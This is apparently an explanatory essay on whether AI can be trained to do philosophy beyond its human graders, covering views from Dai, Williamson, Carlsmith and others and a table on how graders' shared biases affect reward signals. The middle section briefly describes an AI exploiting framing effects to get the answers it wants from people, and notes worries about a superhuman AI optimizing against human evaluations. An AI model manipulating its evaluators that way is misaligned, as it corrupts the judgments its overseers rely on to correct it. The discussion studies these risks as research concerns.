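For example, two AIs might be equally good at mathematics, physics and forecasting, but when a moral principle conflicts with an intuition about a case, one trusts the intuition and the other trusts the principle. The first says that a doctor must not kill a healthy person to save five patients, and the second says that the doctor should. We can't tell which to believe from their scores on checkable questions. Scientists give up theories that conflict with observations, but this supports the first AI only if moral intuitions resemble observations, which critics like Cummins deny.

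Training AI past its graders' own level is more likely to work if philosophy is less unusual than it looks. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) draws on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a science and differs in method from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If he is right, AIs that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too. According to the post, though, Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

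Dai replies that logic and set theory give us a formal account of mathematics, and that we have an imperfect one for scientific reasoning, but nothing similar for philosophy. If philosophy is just another science, why do we understand it so much less? One possible answer is that questions leave philosophy once people can study them precisely. Philosophy would then always seem to lag behind, even if the methods that eventually worked were ordinary ones.

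Some methods have carried over into philosophy. Philosophers use an idea from gambling to argue that rational degrees of belief must follow the laws of probability, because someone whose beliefs break those laws can be led into a set of bets that is sure to lose money. However, Dai's impression is that most cryptographers are intelligent, careful thinkers but not especially good philosophers. This is weak evidence because it depends on Dai's own judgment of who is good at philosophy.

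In the comments on the guest post, Bentham's Bulldog agreed that developers should also check the AIs against philosophical cases where we are confident of the answer. A commenter pointed out that somebody has to decide which answers count as right. Philosophers would probably decide, so their shared errors could return, though through a few cases instead of thousands of grades.

### Philosophy that humans would endorse

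Carlsmith gives human judgment a larger role in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). Carlsmith wants AIs to do the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is correct in some absolute sense.

Carlsmith's reason is that philosophy helps people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. Suppose we are deciding whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to this case, but we could still care about extending them in our own way. Teaching an AI to do this would be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics.

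Carlsmith distinguishes being able to do human-like philosophy from being disposed to do it, and expects the disposition to be harder to achieve. A very advanced AI would know what humans would conclude after reflection, just as an atheist can know what a priest would say. The difficulty is getting the AI to reason as humans would.

On this account, philosophers' agreement is closer to what the developer wants, but their grades can still be wrong. A philosopher's view after ten minutes may differ from the view they would hold after a year of reading and argument. For example, the order of trolley cases influenced philosophers' verdicts, and few people would endorse that influence on reflection.

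AIs could also exploit such effects. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI deciding whether some way of persuading people is manipulative. It could ask them, but it might know which descriptions of the situation will lead them to say yes and which will lead them to say no. To ask the question fairly, the AI would already need a good understanding of manipulation.

Carlsmith would start by training AIs on excellent examples of human philosophy, preferably of people deciding what to do in real situations rather than academic papers. Developers would then use the best human graders, and eventually AI assistance, to judge work that people couldn't have produced. This plan is partly a version of the ladder, with a different standard for success.

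In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai objects that human evaluations don't seem safe when a superhuman AI is optimizing against them. Dai also asks whose philosophy the AI should imitate. Developers could impose their own tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or seek a compromise, but Dai finds none of these acceptable. Carlsmith acknowledges that different people might endorse different philosophies even on reflection, and compares this to the familiar question of whose values an AI should serve.

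### What makes an answer right

The value of philosophers' grades as a reward signal depends partly on what makes a philosophical answer right. The earlier example pooled grades from so many graders that random error disappeared. Half of the remaining variation came from insight and half from a taste that all the graders shared. Whether that taste is an error depends on the question being answered.

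| What makes an answer right | Is the shared taste an error? | Correlation between pooled grades and the right grades |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that don't depend on human judgment | Yes | 0.71 |
| What people would accept on reflection | Only the part that reflection would remove | 0.87, if reflection would remove half of it |
| What philosophers accept now | No | 1.00 |

The last row describes very few philosophical questions, since almost nobody thinks that philosophers can make a theory true by agreeing on it. The first row seems to fit the question of whether there is a god, which, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, our attitudes can't settle. For such questions, Carlsmith's approach would succeed only if human reflection happens to lead to the truth, and the ladder would succeed only if later AIs correct the errors they inherit.

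Ethics might belong in either of the first two rows. If moral facts depend on what people would value under ideal conditions, an AI could in principle discover them by predicting how people would change their minds. Shulman's proposal would then look more promising, because developers can test how well an AI predicts people. If moral facts don't depend on us, people might still be mistaken after reflection, in which case predicting their views accurately wouldn't reveal the moral facts.

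On Forethought's podcast, Bentham's Bulldog leaned toward asking AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, but expected the two to eventually converge. If so, the choice between the first two rows matters less. But a developer who relied on this would assume that human reflection leads to the truth, which is much of what Dai doubts.

The developer also cannot look up which row a question belongs in. Whether moral facts depend on human attitudes is a philosophical question without an answer key, and philosophers disagree about it. An AI could inherit its graders' answer, whether they are realists or anti-realists.
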